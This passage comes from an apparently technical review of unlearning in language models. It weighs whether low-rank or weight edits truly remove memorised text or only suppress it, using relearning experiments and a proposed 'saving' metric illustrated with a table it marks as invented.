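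But unrelated training doesn't always restore the text. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), after an edit to the value matrix, the probability of a memorised secret stayed below 0.3% during 50 steps of training on background text. Training on the secret raised its probability above 90% in one step. This took two or three steps after edits in other places, and two in the unedited model. The paper concludes that the edit had not removed the secret, and reports that a probe still detected memorisation perfectly.

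Neither observation is conclusive. Training on a secret also teaches it to a model that has never seen it, so fast relearning is informative only if such a model learns more slowly. A probe for memorisation may detect only a signal that the model is recalling text. The problem with relearning also affects the test of *BLADE* (2026), a low-rank method for forgetting facts. BLADE scored 0.970 on a combined measure of forgetting and answer quality, compared with 0.828 for the next best of eight methods, but it performed worse after one round of training on the forgotten facts.

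Training an edited model to recover its general ability can also undo the forgetting. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) describes a method that edits the weights and then does this training under a constraint that preserves the forgetting. Without the constraint, general ability recovered most, but accuracy on the forgotten material rose from 29.0% to 44.6%. This matters for the SVD edit of OLMo-2, because Merullo and colleagues suggest that the edited model may need more training to write fluently again. They do not claim to have fully removed memories, and they expect memorised text to resurface after further tuning.

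A model can also fail to relearn the text because the edit has ruined the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) further trained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had been edited to forget material on biological and computer attacks. Two versions with little general damage, made with RMU and Adaptive-RMU, regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little.

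JensUn, the method of Singh and colleagues, shows the strongest resistance without collapse. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to the chosen questions and to behave as before on other text. They report little recovery of the forgotten facts after training on other topics, and little or no recovery of the remaining facts after training on some of the forgotten ones. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about low-rank edits for verbatim text, because JensUn targets facts and does not limit the rank of its edits.

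### Whether a higher rank removes more

No published study seems to vary the rank of an edit to memorised passages and then measure how easily they return. Zhang and colleagues compared ranks but measured only suppression and utility. Liu and colleagues come closest because they included a relearning attack when they varied adapter rank, but their adapter rank does not limit the rank of the final edit. *LUNE* (2025), which also uses adapters, varied the rank from 2 to 32. Forgetting and general ability improved up to a rank of about 16 and then levelled off, but the information may disappear at a different rank.

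*Behemoth* (2026) suggests that even a single stored item can occupy more than a few directions. When the researchers fine-tuned a small model to change one fact, capturing 95% of the change to a weight matrix took up to about 40 of 256 directions. Fine-tuning may use more directions than the fact needs, but an edit of rank five could still leave much of such a change in place.

A higher rank could remove more content or merely do more damage. One can tell these apart by comparing how fast the edited model relearns a memorised passage with how fast it learns a new passage of the same kind and difficulty. Let

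saving = 1 − (steps to relearn the old passage) / (steps to learn the new one)

The following numbers are invented to show the possible results:

| State of the model | Steps for old passage | Steps for new passage | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text suppressed | 2 | 40 | 95% |
| Text suppressed, model damaged | 20 | 400 | 95% |
| Text removed | 40 | 40 | 0% |

An experimenter could make edits of rank 1, 5, 50 and 500, choosing their strengths so that exact recall is equally low after each. If a higher rank removes more content, the saving should fall towards zero. If it only damages the model more, both step counts should rise while the saving stays high.

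Retraining the edited model on half of the memorised passages and testing it on the other half would also help show whether the text was removed or only suppressed. If the edit blocked a signal that the passages share, retraining could restore that signal and bring back the other half too. If the edit deleted the passages' separate contents, the other half should not return.

Until someone runs such a test, the most likely answer is that a higher rank removes more memorised text but also destroys or blocks other things the model has learned. Removing a large amount of text requires deleting many directions, and the K-FAC edit, which did this, also made the model worse at arithmetic and at recalling rare facts.

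### Fewer quotations or guaranteed deletion

A gated edit to hidden states suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and wants fewer accidental quotations. The company can adjust the edit or switch it off, and users cannot bypass it by loading the weights. It offers no protection if the company publishes the weights, and it can fail on text with as few as eight copies, as the customer-record test shows.

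Edits to the weights suit a published model better, because users receive only the edited version. The K-FAC and SVD edits can reduce quotation of many passages without anyone having to list them, while the small edits of Hakimi and colleagues suit complaints about particular passages. None of these edits has been shown to stop a determined user from recovering the text.

If a court or regulator requires a guarantee of deletion, the developer would have to retrain the model without the text and all its copies. Singh and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice for large models, which is why approximate methods exist. A developer who uses one can report which prompts and training attacks failed to recover the text, but cannot truthfully say that the text has been removed.
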